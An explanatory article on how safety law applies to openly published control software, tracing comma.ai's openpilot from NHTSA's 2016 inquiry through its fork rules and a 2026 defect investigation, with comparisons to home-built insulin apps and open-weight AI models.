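# Open release and safety regulation: driving software, home-built insulin systems and open-weight AI

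## How safety law reaches control software, and what publishing it could change

Open release means publishing software, or the trained parameters of an AI model, so that anyone can copy, change and run it. It concerns safety regulators when the release is control software, which acts on a physical system such as a car's steering or an insulin pump without a person approving each action. But legislators mostly wrote safety law for companies that make a finished product, sell it and remain responsible for it afterwards.

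A company that is not ready to satisfy a regulator can publish its software instead of selling it, and leave users to install it. The American company comma.ai did this on November 30, 2016. It had planned to sell a kit that would add partial self-driving to certain Honda and Acura cars, and a federal safety agency had started asking questions about it. Fortune (2016) reported that comma.ai posted all of its driving code on the code-hosting site GitHub, along with plans for the hardware, rather than fight regulators for the chance to sell the kit. The software, openpilot, provides Level 2 driver assistance, which means it steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Ten years later people still use it, and comma.ai lists more than 350 compatible cars.

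Did publishing its driving software free comma.ai from legal responsibility, from the regulator, or from neither? The same question applies to people with type 1 diabetes who share insulin-dosing software and to AI companies that let anyone download their models.

### Code, weights, forks and licences

Source code is the text programmers write to create a program. For many programs, someone has to build that text into a ready-to-run file before a phone or computer can use it. An AI model has source code too, but most of what it can do depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and data used to produce them.

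A fork is a modified copy of a published project that someone other than the original developer maintains. For example, sunnypilot is a fork of openpilot that changes how the driving assistance switches on and off. comma.ai, the original developer, is upstream, and the people behind sunnypilot are downstream developers. A car running a fork may be using code that the upstream developer neither wrote nor tested.

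Publishers normally attach a licence that sets the terms on which others may use their code. openpilot carries the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost any use and disclaims all warranties. comma.ai adds that the software is for research and is not a product, and that users must obey local law and cover the company's costs if their use of the software leads to a claim against it. But legislators and courts, not the developer, decide whether the software is a product.

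### What regulators and courts can take hold of

Most duties in safety law fall on a manufacturer, the legal person answerable for a product, though each law defines the word in its own way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, expects a manufacturer to report defects, notify owners and provide a remedy, usually free. These duties depend on the agency being able to find the manufacturer. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook*, revised in May 2026, a foreign manufacturer must name a permanent US resident as its agent before it offers anything for import, so that the agency has someone to serve with legal papers. It is hard to see how a scattered group of volunteers sharing a code repository would fit this scheme.

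Many duties also begin only when someone supplies a product to others. European law calls the first supply of a product in the course of a commercial activity "placing on the market", whether or not the supplier charges for it. Supplying software for free therefore does not by itself avoid these duties, although several European laws contain exemptions for free and open-source software.

In 2018, lawyers advised the German Diabetes Association on home-built automated insulin delivery, in which a glucose sensor, an algorithm and an insulin pump adjust dosing together. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) summarises their conclusions. A patient who assembles such a system commits no crime, but one who builds it and passes it to someone else can be prosecuted under the German medical devices act of the time and is also liable for it under product liability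 law, even though the software and pump may be identical. The lawyers also warned that a clinician who merely puts a patient in touch with an expert user might face prosecution for placing an uncertified device on the market. Their opinion applies only in Germany and is legal advice, not a court judgment.

People injured by a product can also sue. In a negligence case, they must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for the injury it causes, however careful the seller was. A court can hear either kind of case even if no agency has examined the product, but the injured person needs a defendant they can identify, preferably one with money or insurance.

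The remaining two handles belong to regulators. A product must pass premarket review before anyone may sell it. Defect authority lets a regulator investigate a product already in use and require a recall. American law relies on the two quite differently for medical devices and cars.

### Medical devices before sale, cars after it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and exempts most of the lowest class from review. For most devices in the middle class, the maker files a 510(k), a submission showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The average 510(k) runs to more than 1,000 pages, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. When a 510(k) is required, the maker cannot distribute the device commercially until the FDA sends a letter authorizing it, according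 to the agency's *Overview of Device Regulation*. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to another device. A third route, called De Novo, is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predecessor to compare with. Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, and the FDA checks whether recalls work.

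No federal agency approves a car, or a car part, before sale. Around January 2021, James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, contrasted this with the many other countries that require a permit or "type approval" first. American manufacturers certify their own compliance with the federal safety standards, which cover only a small part of a vehicle. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* lists thirteen kinds of equipment with their own standards, including tires, brake hoses and child seats. Driver-assistance software is not on the list, and the maker of equipment outside the standards has nothing to certify.

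The software is still within NHTSA's powers. In a bulletin that appeared about ten weeks before comma.ai published its code, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software, including aftermarket updates, counts as motor vehicle equipment, and that the agency can require a recall whether or not a specific standard exists. Under the bulletin, more than a trivial number of failures can amount to a defect, whether they occur in normal use or under misuse that the maker could have foreseen. If the agency already knows the root cause of a software hazard, it need not wait for any failures. One example, close to openpilot's situation, is a system that lets the driver give up control but makes too little allowance for a distracted driver who must suddenly take over again. NHTSA considers that such a system may pose an unreasonable risk by its design.

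The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, and it does not address code that a developer gives away. The statute behind it covers parts "manufactured or sold" to improve a vehicle. Because of the "or", it appears to cover free parts too. It is less clear whether posting source code counts as manufacturing a part.

A developer who publishes code has different things to gain under medical device law and car safety law. Medical device law requires review before sale, but a patient who builds a system at home from published code distributes nothing commercially and may never face that review. Car safety law has no such requirement. comma.ai needed no federal approval to sell its kit in 2016, but it had to deal with an agency that could ask questions before the sale and order a recall afterwards. Publication would make much difference for car software only if it weakened the agency's power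 to order a recall.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who thinks that publication takes software out of regulation may mean any of these:

- Responsibility: publication shifts legal responsibility from the developer to the user.
- Authority: publication removes the regulator's legal power over the software.
- Reach: publication removes the regulator's practical ability to act.

Each of the three claims, about responsibility, authority and reach, can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a programmer gives away a program that steers cars, and a fault in it makes some of them swerve near motorway exits. In one country, the courts hold the drivers liable because they chose to install it. The regulator can still order the programmer to fix the fault, and the fix arrives overnight because every copy fetches updates from the programmer's server. Only the responsibility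 claim is true there. In a second country, the safety statute covers only things that someone sells, so the regulator has no power over the free program. But the courts make the programmer pay for the crashes, and the regulator can stop them by regulating an adapter that the program needs, which a single company sells and the statute covers. Only the authority claim is true there. In a third country, the programmer is liable and the regulator can order any recall it likes, but thousands of people hold copies, nobody has a list of them, and the copies never check for updates. The cars keep swerving despite a valid order, so only the reach claim is true.

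The lawyers interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* in December 2016 (Hotz founded comma.ai) mostly thought that whoever used the code bore the risk, but with large exceptions. Heather Meeker, a specialist in software licensing, said that nobody can disclaim product liability for personal injury, and that a person can count as a seller without taking money. She gave the example of someone who hands out free lightbulbs in the street and may be liable if they explode. Product liability applies only if the software is a product, and Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, said he did not know whether it was. Michael Overly, who works on software licences, pointed out that the licence binds only the people who accept it, so a pedestrian hit by the car could sue the developer for negligence. He suggested that users also promise to pay any damages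 the developer owes. comma.ai's terms now contain a promise of that sort, but it is worth only as much as the user can pay, and it does not stop the pedestrian from suing. All these opinions, given to a magazine, were predictions of what courts would do.

The authority claim gets some support from a federal law that forbids businesses to disable safety equipment required by the standards. In a March 2002 letter to a firm that adapts vehicles, NHTSA confirmed that this ban covers manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses, but not individuals who modify their own cars, though state law may cover them. At least one federal rule therefore stops applying when the car's owner does the work instead of a company. The authority claim is much broader than this, however. The ban applies to the person who alters the car, and NHTSA's power over defective equipment does not depend on who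 installs it.

Even with ordinary products, regulators often can't reach every owner. According to figures from the market research firm J.D. Power, cited by the Congressional Research Service (2017), owners had the repair done in 67% of cases when a recall between 2013 and 2015 covered fewer than 10,000 vehicles, but in only 49% when it covered more than a million. This was partly because large numbers of owners are hard to find and notify. Published code may have neither a known manufacturer, as those vehicles did, nor a customer list.

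A regulator may not hear of the harm. Oliver and colleagues found no established system for recording adverse events with home-built insulin delivery, although the FDA had by then issued a warning after one report. On the other hand, half of a million cars is a poor benchmark, because a program that updates over the air could reach a larger share without anyone visiting a dealer, whether or not its code is public.

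### The parts of a release

Whether a regulator can still enforce rules after a release depends a good deal on what the developer withholds. The developer can separately release or withhold the code, a ready-to-run program, hardware, updates and online services. Anything users still need after the release is a possible point of enforcement.

AAPS is an insulin-dosing app for Android phones. Its developers publish the code but offer no ready-made app to download, and they give medical device regulation as the reason. They tell users that it is legal to build the app for oneself but not to give a copy to anyone else. This is the project's own reading of the law, though it agrees with the German opinion. Users once needed programming tools on a computer to build the app. The method the project now recommends runs in a phone's browser and saves the finished app to the user's online storage, so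 having to build the app is now much less of an obstacle.

comma.ai divides things differently. It gives away the code and sells the hardware. Its shop page, *comma four*, offers a windshield-mounted computer with cameras for $799, and the fine print explains that the device does not ship with software capable of controlling a car. The buyer installs openpilot or a fork separately. The warranty covers hardware defects. On the same page comma.ai advertises the device as one that runs openpilot, so a regulator would have to decide whether to judge the box as it leaves the warehouse or as its buyers will plainly use it. The company also sells an optional subscription that includes online video storage. No core function depends on it, which makes it a weak chokepoint: comma.ai could cut a user off from the service, and the car would still steer itself.

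Users of Loop, an insulin-dosing app for the iPhone, do not get updates through Apple's app store. LoopKit, the project behind the app, releases new versions a few times a year, and users install each one themselves, though one member of a family can do it for the rest. A fix for a fault in the dosing code therefore protects users only once it is installed, and neither the developers nor the FDA can push it to their phones.

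Someone can still take published code through review. Tidepool took Loop's source code, brought it into the kind of quality system regulators require, and obtained FDA clearance for the result, as T1D Exchange recounts. Until then, the project had lacked an organisation willing to act as manufacturer. Its code is now in both the apps that patients build at home and a cleared product with a manufacturer behind it.

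AI systems have more separable parts than these. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to sorting models into "open" and "closed" because an AI system also depends on data, computing power, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), operating records and the people who run it. A developer can share or withhold many of these separately. Weights are the hardest part to take back. Once they are public, the developer cannot patch the copies, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. Running a large model still takes a lot of computing power, but users can buy or rent that from someone other than the developer.

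## The comma one: from a federal inquiry to open-source driving software

comma.ai did not originally plan to give its software away. George Hotz, its founder, who had become famous at 17 for unlocking the iPhone, showed an early version of a driving device to Bloomberg in December 2015 and promised to ship it within a year for less than $1,000. He launched it in September 2016 as the comma one, at $999. According to Crowe (2016), in *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*, Hotz presented it as the equivalent of Tesla's Autopilot for people who did not want to buy a new car. In the company's photos the box took the place of the rear-view mirror. It sent commands over the car's internal network to keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one in front.

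On October 20 comma.ai published a short defence of the device. The Honda Civic it worked with already had lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. The company argued that the comma one did both better, so it should be legal wherever Honda's system was. It promised that pressing either pedal or the cancel button would immediately return control to the driver, and that the device would stay within the limits Honda set for its own system. It also told customers to keep paying attention, because the device took over none of the driver's responsibilities.

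Hotz had made a similar argument after the California Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter in January 2016. He replied that the state's requirements did not apply to a system that needed constant monitoring by the driver, according to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016).

### The letter and the fifteen questions

NHTSA did not accept the argument. In a letter dated October 27, 2016, its chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, wrote that the device might endanger comma.ai's customers and other road users. He strongly encouraged the company to delay selling the device until it could ensure that the device was safe. He wrote that it was "insufficient to assert" that the product "does not remove any of the driver's responsibilities", because some drivers would very probably use it in ways that went beyond its purpose.

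The letter came with a special order, a formal demand for information. It contained fifteen questions, which comma.ai had to answer by November 10 or face a fine of $21,000 a day. NHTSA wanted to know how owners would install the device, how its features differed from the car's own, which vehicles it worked with, what weather and roads it could handle, and how it would affect the factory safety systems. The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016) pointed out that a company planning to ship in less than a month should already have had installation instructions.

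NHTSA's request to delay was advice, not a ban, and its order required only answers. The Detroit Bureau made the same point at the time, reporting that NHTSA had warned Hotz that selling the device would be a bad idea but had not told him not to. The agency said it could prohibit the sale if it found the device defective, but it had made no such finding. Some later accounts blur this. Zaleski (2017), in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*, wrote that NHTSA had threatened daily fines if comma.ai put untested technology on the road, but the fine was for failing to answer.

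Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day, with thirteen days left to reply. Writing on Twitter from Shenzhen, China, he complained that NHTSA had opened with threats and had not attempted a dialogue, and said he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

Commentators disagreed about whether Hotz or NHTSA was being unreasonable. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) called the questions ordinary, noted that the site's staff had asked Hotz many of the same ones, and suggested that he might be taking the chance to drop an unfinished product. In Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, worried that such letters would frighten the whole industry and favour big companies with testing and compliance departments.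 He also noted that the letter's sentence about misuse applied just as well to Tesla, one of whose drivers had died in May 2016 with Autopilot switched on.

Templeton has a point about comma.ai's size. The company was funded by $3.1 million of seed money, and a fine of $21,000 a day would have used all of it in about five months. But it could have avoided the fine by replying to the inquiry, and it did not need a large compliance department to explain how the device attached to the car.

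### Publishing the code and returning to hardware

Five weeks after the letter, on November 30, comma.ai published openpilot and the plans for the comma Neo, a device to run it. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, wrote that the goals of open-sourcing the code were to circumvent regulators and to improve the software quickly. The wording about regulators is Korosec's, not a quotation from Hotz. An NHTSA spokesman said the agency had no comment on comma.ai at that time.

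Hotz talked mostly about data. He wanted a network of cars that would send driving data back to comma.ai, and he thought 100 home-built devices would make it the second-largest such network, after Tesla's. He compared the plan to Google giving away Android. The company had redesigned parts of the Neo to make it easier for hobbyists to build, and it still hoped to find partners who would turn it into a product. Half a day after the release, people on the forum were trying to adapt the code to older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. The release may have been partly a way around NHTSA and partly a business plan that comma.ai had other reasons to pursue, but the available evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

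Few people built one at first, and in August 2017 Hotz counted 73 drivers using openpilot. By then comma.ai had begun selling hardware again, starting with the Panda, an $88 device that plugged into the car's diagnostic port and recorded braking, steering and speed. Zaleski reported that the company planned to sell hardware and software together as an aftermarket package, and later to sell subscriptions to its driving data. By early 2021 owners were driving thousands of miles with the comma two, a windshield-mounted computer.

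The current model, the comma four, went on sale in 2025 for $999, the same price as the cancelled comma one, and has since become cheaper. comma.ai makes it in its own factory in San Diego. The main legal difference from the comma one is that, according to the shop's fine print, the buyer installs the driving software, not comma.ai. But comma.ai announced at the launch that the most commonly installed software was already cached on the device, so a buyer could set it up without Wi-Fi and be driving within five minutes. It is not obvious how this fits with the fine print, and a regulator who wanted to treat the comma four as a complete driver-assistance system would probably start with the cached software.

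In 2025 comma.ai reported more than 10,000 active users, who had driven over 100 million miles, 56% of them with openpilot engaged. openpilot started with a few Hondas and Acuras and now supports hundreds of models. These are the company's own figures, and the mileage is weak evidence about safety. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 56 million miles of ordinary driving might well pass without one.

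### What the law lets NHTSA do

NHTSA's powers over such a device come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act) and depend first on whether the device counts as motor vehicle equipment. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which contains the act, that term covers parts meant to improve a vehicle and parts made or sold "as an accessory or addition" to it. The comma one easily fits this definition, and comma.ai had itself called the device an aftermarket upgrade. That description helped the company's argument that the device was as legal as Honda's system, but it is also close to the statutory wording.

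It is less clear whether software released without a device counts as motor vehicle equipment. In its September 2016 bulletin, NHTSA (2016) treated software as equipment and promised further guidance on when certain devices count. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) later described Level 2 systems as motor vehicle equipment and defined the term to include any software used to control a vehicle. That definition applies only within the order, so a developer who published code and sold nothing could still dispute it in court.

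The Safety Act allows NHTSA to demand answers from "any person", whether an individual or a company. Recall duties fall on a manufacturer, which the statute defines as a person who manufactures or assembles vehicles or equipment, or imports them for resale. In 2016 a reader of The Truth About Cars wondered whether Hotz qualified as a manufacturer, since he seemed to have built only a prototype and NHTSA's letter said that he "intends to sell". This might have been a reasonable objection to a recall, but there was nothing to recall, and NHTSA could send him a special order whether or not he was a manufacturer.

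Publishing code probably affects NHTSA's power to ask questions less than any of its other powers. The agency could send a special order to a volunteer who has written steering software and never sold anything, if it knew who the volunteer was. If the volunteer ignored the order, NHTSA could ask the Justice Department to go to court. By 2025 the maximum penalty had risen to $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

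The recall power is stronger but has more conditions. It requires a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and a manufacturer to fix it. Case law supports the 2016 bulletin's positions on early action and foreseeable misuse. In the 2021 order, NHTSA cited two appeals court decisions against General Motors, one from 1977 on acting before injuries happen and one from 1975 on the misuse of pickup trucks. NHTSA applies the reasoning of the 1975 case to drivers who rely too much on driver assistance.

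The 1975 case explains why Hemmersbaugh gave so little weight to comma.ai's main argument. The company addressed who is responsible for watching the road, while NHTSA was asking whether the device would be safe when used by people who predictably stop watching. Even if a driver is fully to blame for a crash and loses the resulting lawsuit, the device in the car can still be defective and subject to recall.

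Installation falls under a different rule, the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment, which applies to businesses but not to individual owners. The comma one took the place of the rear-view mirror, and one of the federal standards concerns rear visibility. A dealer who removed the mirror to install the device might therefore have broken the rule, but an owner who did so at home would not have.

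NHTSA has applied the exception to other add-ons. In a letter in NHTSA's *Interpretation Files Search*, a company that makes mobility aids asked about platform lifts that attach to the outside of a vehicle, and about the federal requirement for a backup camera. The agency answered that the Safety Act allowed vehicle owners to install the lifts. The exception is useful to makers of aftermarket devices because they can leave installation to the customer. A company could use it in the same way to sell a completely closed device, without publishing the software.

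In 2025 NHTSA confirmed its authority over systems like openpilot, telling the car site Jalopnik that aftermarket driver-assistance systems are "subject to NHTSA's defect authority" and that a company must recall equipment that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It also mentioned the exception for individuals. Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Self-Driving Systems Are A Menace To Your Safety* concluded that NHTSA could recall these systems but lets them escape through a loophole. That conclusion confuses the owner's exception with the manufacturer's recall duty. The exception protects the owner who installs the device but not the company that made it, so if NHTSA has left comma.ai alone, the exception is not the reason.

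Jalopnik found that nobody else was checking aftermarket systems that take active control of a car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars and their driver-assistance systems, said it had no plans to evaluate them. SEMA, the trade association for aftermarket parts, knew of no industry guidelines for validating their safety.

### The crash-reporting order

In its 2021 order, NHTSA used its power to question "any person" to require listed companies to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. The list included comma.ai, which had published its code more than four years earlier, and named Hotz as the recipient at the company's San Diego address.

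comma.ai is still on the list in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Under the current version, a company must report a crash on a public road if its Level 2 system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days. The 2021 version allowed one day and also covered crashes after which a Level 2 vehicle had to be towed.

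For a company that makes equipment, the duty covers any vehicle whose Level 2 system includes the company's hardware or software. On a plain reading, this would include a car steered by a comma four even if the owner had installed someone else's fork. The order also defines "manufacturer" more broadly than the statute does, to include anyone who develops equipment as well as anyone who makes it. NHTSA could therefore add to the order a developer who only publishes code.

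A company has to report only the crashes it hears about, but any source counts, including news reports, customer messages and lawsuits. It must report before checking whether the account is true. Jalopnik found Reddit users describing collisions that happened while an aftermarket system was active, and some of these users had not told the police about the device. If such a post described a serious enough crash, the five days to report would probably start when someone at comma.ai read it.

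NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public page on the scheme, says the reports have gaps because makers of Level 2 systems may not learn of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts them. comma.ai may be better placed than most to learn of crashes, since it trains openpilot on driving recorded by its users' devices. But Jalopnik also found users whose insurers had refused their claims, which gives some owners a reason to keep quiet about a crash.

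comma.ai must report any qualifying crash it learns of, unless NHTSA has excused it. The agency has told a limited number of the listed companies that they need not report because they are not currently doing anything the order covers, but its page does not name them. It would be odd for NHTSA to excuse comma.ai, which sells a device for Level 2 driving. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), twelve companies had reported 392 Level 2 crashes by May 2022, with Tesla, Honda and Subaru reporting the most.

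Web searches turn up no crash report from comma.ai, and no recall or defect investigation of its products since 2016. NHTSA announces recalls and investigations publicly, so this is fairly good evidence that there have been none. It is weak evidence about crash reports, because NHTSA releases those as data files listing each report under the company's name, and a web search could easily miss an entry.

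The scheme looks likely to last. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the order would stay in its current form, with 106 companies on the list, and that NHTSA planned to turn it into a regulation. NHTSA refused one commenter's request to drop Level 2 systems, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It also repeated that individual consumers have no duty to report.

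### Did publication defeat the regulator?

One could argue that Hotz succeeded, if his aim was to get his software onto the road without having to satisfy NHTSA first. In October 2016 NHTSA urged comma.ai to keep a $999 device off the road until the company could ensure that it was safe. News reports from 2016 mention no answers to its fifteen questions. comma.ai now sells a cheaper device for far more cars, and no regulator reviewed it before it went on sale.

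It is less clear which of NHTSA's powers he escaped. The comma one would not have needed federal approval either. The agency could have sent another special order once the code appeared, and it still could. The published code may even have provided some of the information NHTSA first asked for, such as which cars the software supported and how it controlled them. NHTSA has since put comma.ai on its crash-reporting list and stated publicly that aftermarket systems are subject to recall. A recall would not be especially hard to carry out, because comma.ai has a factory, ships devices to paying customers and can update them over the air. Owners running forks would be harder to reach.

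NHTSA therefore seems to have kept its powers but not used the strongest of them. It is less clear whether this was a choice, because there is no public sign that anyone at the agency considered a case against openpilot and decided to drop it. NHTSA may have looked and found no defect, or it may never have looked very hard. Openpilot's ten thousand users are few compared with the millions of cars that have factory-fitted Level 2 systems, and the agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year.

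Hotz did benefit from the timing, however. In October 2016 nobody owned a comma one, so a letter and a list of questions from NHTSA were enough to end the product. To take openpilot off the road now, the agency would have to establish a defect and defend that finding against a company with a business to protect, and many owners would still have the code.

The comma.ai case also can't show what would happen to a developer who publishes driving code and sells nothing. comma.ai was in that position only at the beginning, when openpilot had few users. Their small number could easily explain NHTSA's silence, regardless of whether the code was open source.

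## Modified versions of openpilot and who polices them

Someone setting up a comma device can enter a web address and install a fork, a modified version of openpilot, instead of the original. No regulator checks the fork first. Most of the rules come from comma.ai, which tells other developers what they may change freely and bans people from its servers for breaking them. The rules are based on openpilot's design, in which comma.ai separated the software that drives the car from the software that limits the driving.

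### The code between the computer and the car

openpilot's driving decisions come from a neural network, a program that developers train on examples instead of writing by hand. It takes in camera images and proposes where the car should go and how fast. Other code turns the proposal into steering, braking and accelerator commands. Before these reach the car they go through the panda, a small processor that connects the device to the car's internal network. The panda runs its own short program, which blocks any command that breaks its rules. This program is openpilot's safety layer.

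comma.ai explained the rules in a blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. The panda keeps a variable called "controls allowed", and openpilot can send control messages to the car only while it is on. The driver turns it on by switching on cruise control and turns it off by cancelling cruise control. Pressing the brake must always turn it off immediately, so the neural network cannot keep steering after the driver brakes, whatever it proposes. comma.ai was more relaxed about the accelerator. Pressing it also cancelled control in the standard version at the time, but comma.ai accepted an option that let the driver speed up without disengaging, since Tesla and General Motors allowed the same.

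The panda also limits how strongly openpilot can act. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, the limits follow two international standards, and under them the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways. A metre is about enough to take a Toyota RAV4 from the middle of an American highway lane across the line. An attentive driver therefore has a little under a second to correct the worst steering error the panda allows, and a driver looking at a phone could easily miss it.

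openpilot tries to prevent that with driver monitoring. A camera faces the driver, and the software sounds an alert when it detects distraction. This part runs on the device's main computer, not on the panda.

### Does safety depend on the neural network?

In the blog post, comma.ai claimed that functional safety, meaning protection against hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, does not rely on the neural network or any other software on the device's main computer. comma.ai reasoned that a Level 2 driver must always be ready to take over, so doing nothing is always a safe option for the software. The driver can count on openpilot only to avoid actions like jerking the wheel and to stop acting once the driver brakes, and must never count on it to brake for an obstacle. The panda enforces both protections, so a developer can replace the whole neural network without affecting them.

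comma.ai has used this freedom itself. For *openpilot 0.11* it trained the driving model entirely inside a simulator that was also a neural network, built from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. Earlier models did not reliably choose reasonable speeds on the highway, and comma.ai reported that the new one did better.

It also reworked the tests of the safety layer for the same release. One of them inserts errors into the safety code and checks that the other tests detect them. This used to take 45 minutes and now takes 30 seconds. Such tests can show that the panda blocks a steering command that is too strong, but not that the car will brake for a stopped vehicle, because the safety layer does not require the car to brake for anything.

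Suppose the network fails to detect a police car parked in the lane ahead and sends commands to continue at 70 mph. Every command is within the limits, so the panda blocks nothing, and the car hits the police car unless the driver reacts. By comma.ai's definition, functional safety was intact throughout. If the network detects the police car late, the limits can even keep the car from stopping in time. In 2018 comma.ai capped openpilot's braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, and at that rate a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 140 metres to stop. A driver braking hard on a dry road could stop in roughly half that distance. The cap is reasonable, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently in front of traffic, but it leaves emergency stops to the driver.

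comma.ai's claim is therefore true only if the attentive driver counts as part of the safety system. comma.ai more or less says so. The first principle in its post is that the driver must always be paying attention, and its *Safety* page calls alertness "necessary, but not sufficient". But then the software that keeps the driver alert matters for safety too, and that software relies on a neural network of its own and runs on the main computer. The post ends by telling developers to leave both the panda code and driver monitoring alone. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to square with the claim that nothing on the main computer matters for functional safety.

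### comma.ai's rules for forks

The MIT licence lets anyone change any part of openpilot, including the safety layer. comma.ai therefore enforces its rules through its trademark and its servers, which the licence does not give away.

Under the current rules, a fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation (commands that move the car too strongly). Developers who change the safety code also may not use the openpilot trademark, and they must keep the full set of safety tests, add any tests their changes require, and pass them all. If a developer breaks the rules, comma.ai bans both the developer and the fork's users, even those who never read its code.

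sunnypilot has adopted these rules as its own. According to sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, all its official versions follow comma.ai's policy, and anyone who breaks it faces a ban from sunnypilot's channels as well as comma.ai's. The list forbids weakening driver monitoring. It also requires that openpilot give up control of speed when the driver brakes and not resume by itself when the driver releases the pedal. The braking rule covers acceleration and deceleration but does not mention steering. It seems narrower than the principle in comma.ai's blog post, under which the brake cancels all control.

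APilot, a Korean fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, added features such as stopping at traffic lights and engaging automatically once the driver fastens the seat belt. On APilot's page, from about 2023, the developer warns that comma.ai has put the fork on its list of bad or unsafe forks, probably because of changes to driver monitoring and various convenience options. According to notes in Korean, the fork also changes the panda code. The developer tells users that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running APilot, that they are responsible for any ban or accident, and that anyone with doubts should install the official version.

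The warning is candid, and it shows how little the listing could do, because the developer kept offering the fork after comma.ai called it unsafe. Neither the sentence about accidents nor comma.ai's own disclaimer binds other road users.

### Two changes and a ban

Suppose a Toyota Corolla owner maintains a fork and shares it on GitHub. She thinks the car follows others too closely, so she lengthens the gap and makes the braking gentler. This code is outside the safety layer and unrelated to driver monitoring. In its blog post, comma.ai invites changes to tuning, the models, the interface and the sensors. She can skip the extra safety tests without being banned. If she makes a mistake and the software sends a command for far too much steering, the panda will block it.

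The panda would not protect her from every bad choice, however. She could have shortened the gap instead, and the fork rules don't forbid that, although APilot's developer marks a similar setting with a warning about rear-end collisions. Even a real improvement, such as smoother tuning, could make drivers less attentive, and comma.ai's safety argument depends on their attention. Drivers tend to do more things besides driving when a Level 2 system steers for longer without interruption, according to research that federal crash investigators cited in 2026.

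Next she finds that the car can't hold its lane in sharp bends, because the panda limits the steering. She raises the limit in the safety code, which means she has to stop using the openpilot trademark. The tests also fail, because the code now accepts commands that it should reject, and she isn't allowed to drop them. If she publishes the fork anyway, comma.ai can ban her and everyone who installs it, because the fork weakens an actuation check. By contrast, a developer who adds a new make of car may need new safety code, and the rules allow it if the tests cover the addition and pass.

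The ban cuts her off from comma.ai's servers, so she can no longer upload drives, view them through the company's online service or use its video storage. But her car still steers itself, with the higher steering limit, because the neural network and the safety code run on the device and the fork comes from GitHub, not from comma.ai.

A ban is therefore a mild penalty, especially for drivers who never wanted to upload anything. openpilot sends driving data to comma.ai by default, but users can turn this off, and comma.ai would then be less likely to notice which fork they run. A ban also cuts off data from the devices comma.ai considers most dangerous, which makes it harder for the company to learn of a crash or work out what happened.

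### Evidence from ratings and crashes

In 2020 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports rated the comma two highly in its evaluation of driver-assistance systems, as the Chinese magazine 汽车商业评论 recalled in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). That rating is of little use today, because comma.ai has since replaced both the hardware and the driving model, and test drives can't show how often users crash. No independent organisation appears to have tested openpilot since. comma.ai itself tests each version in simulation, on its devices and in cars before releasing it.

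The crash evidence is more recent and more worrying. NHTSA had apparently taken no enforcement action over openpilot in the ten years since the comma one, but it opened a defect investigation on September 21, 2026. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the investigation covers openpilot and about 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations. In all five crashes, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles.

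Lambert found reports on four of the five crashes in NHTSA's public data. Three of the five went as follows:

- **Missouri, September 2025.** A 2020 Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph and caused serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court documents, said that the driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph and fallen asleep.
- **Louisiana, February 2026.** A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway. comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, identified the software as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. A police account that seems to describe the same crash says the RAV4 hit an empty police car with its warning lights on, and that two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.
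- **Utah, July 2026.** A 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 mph.

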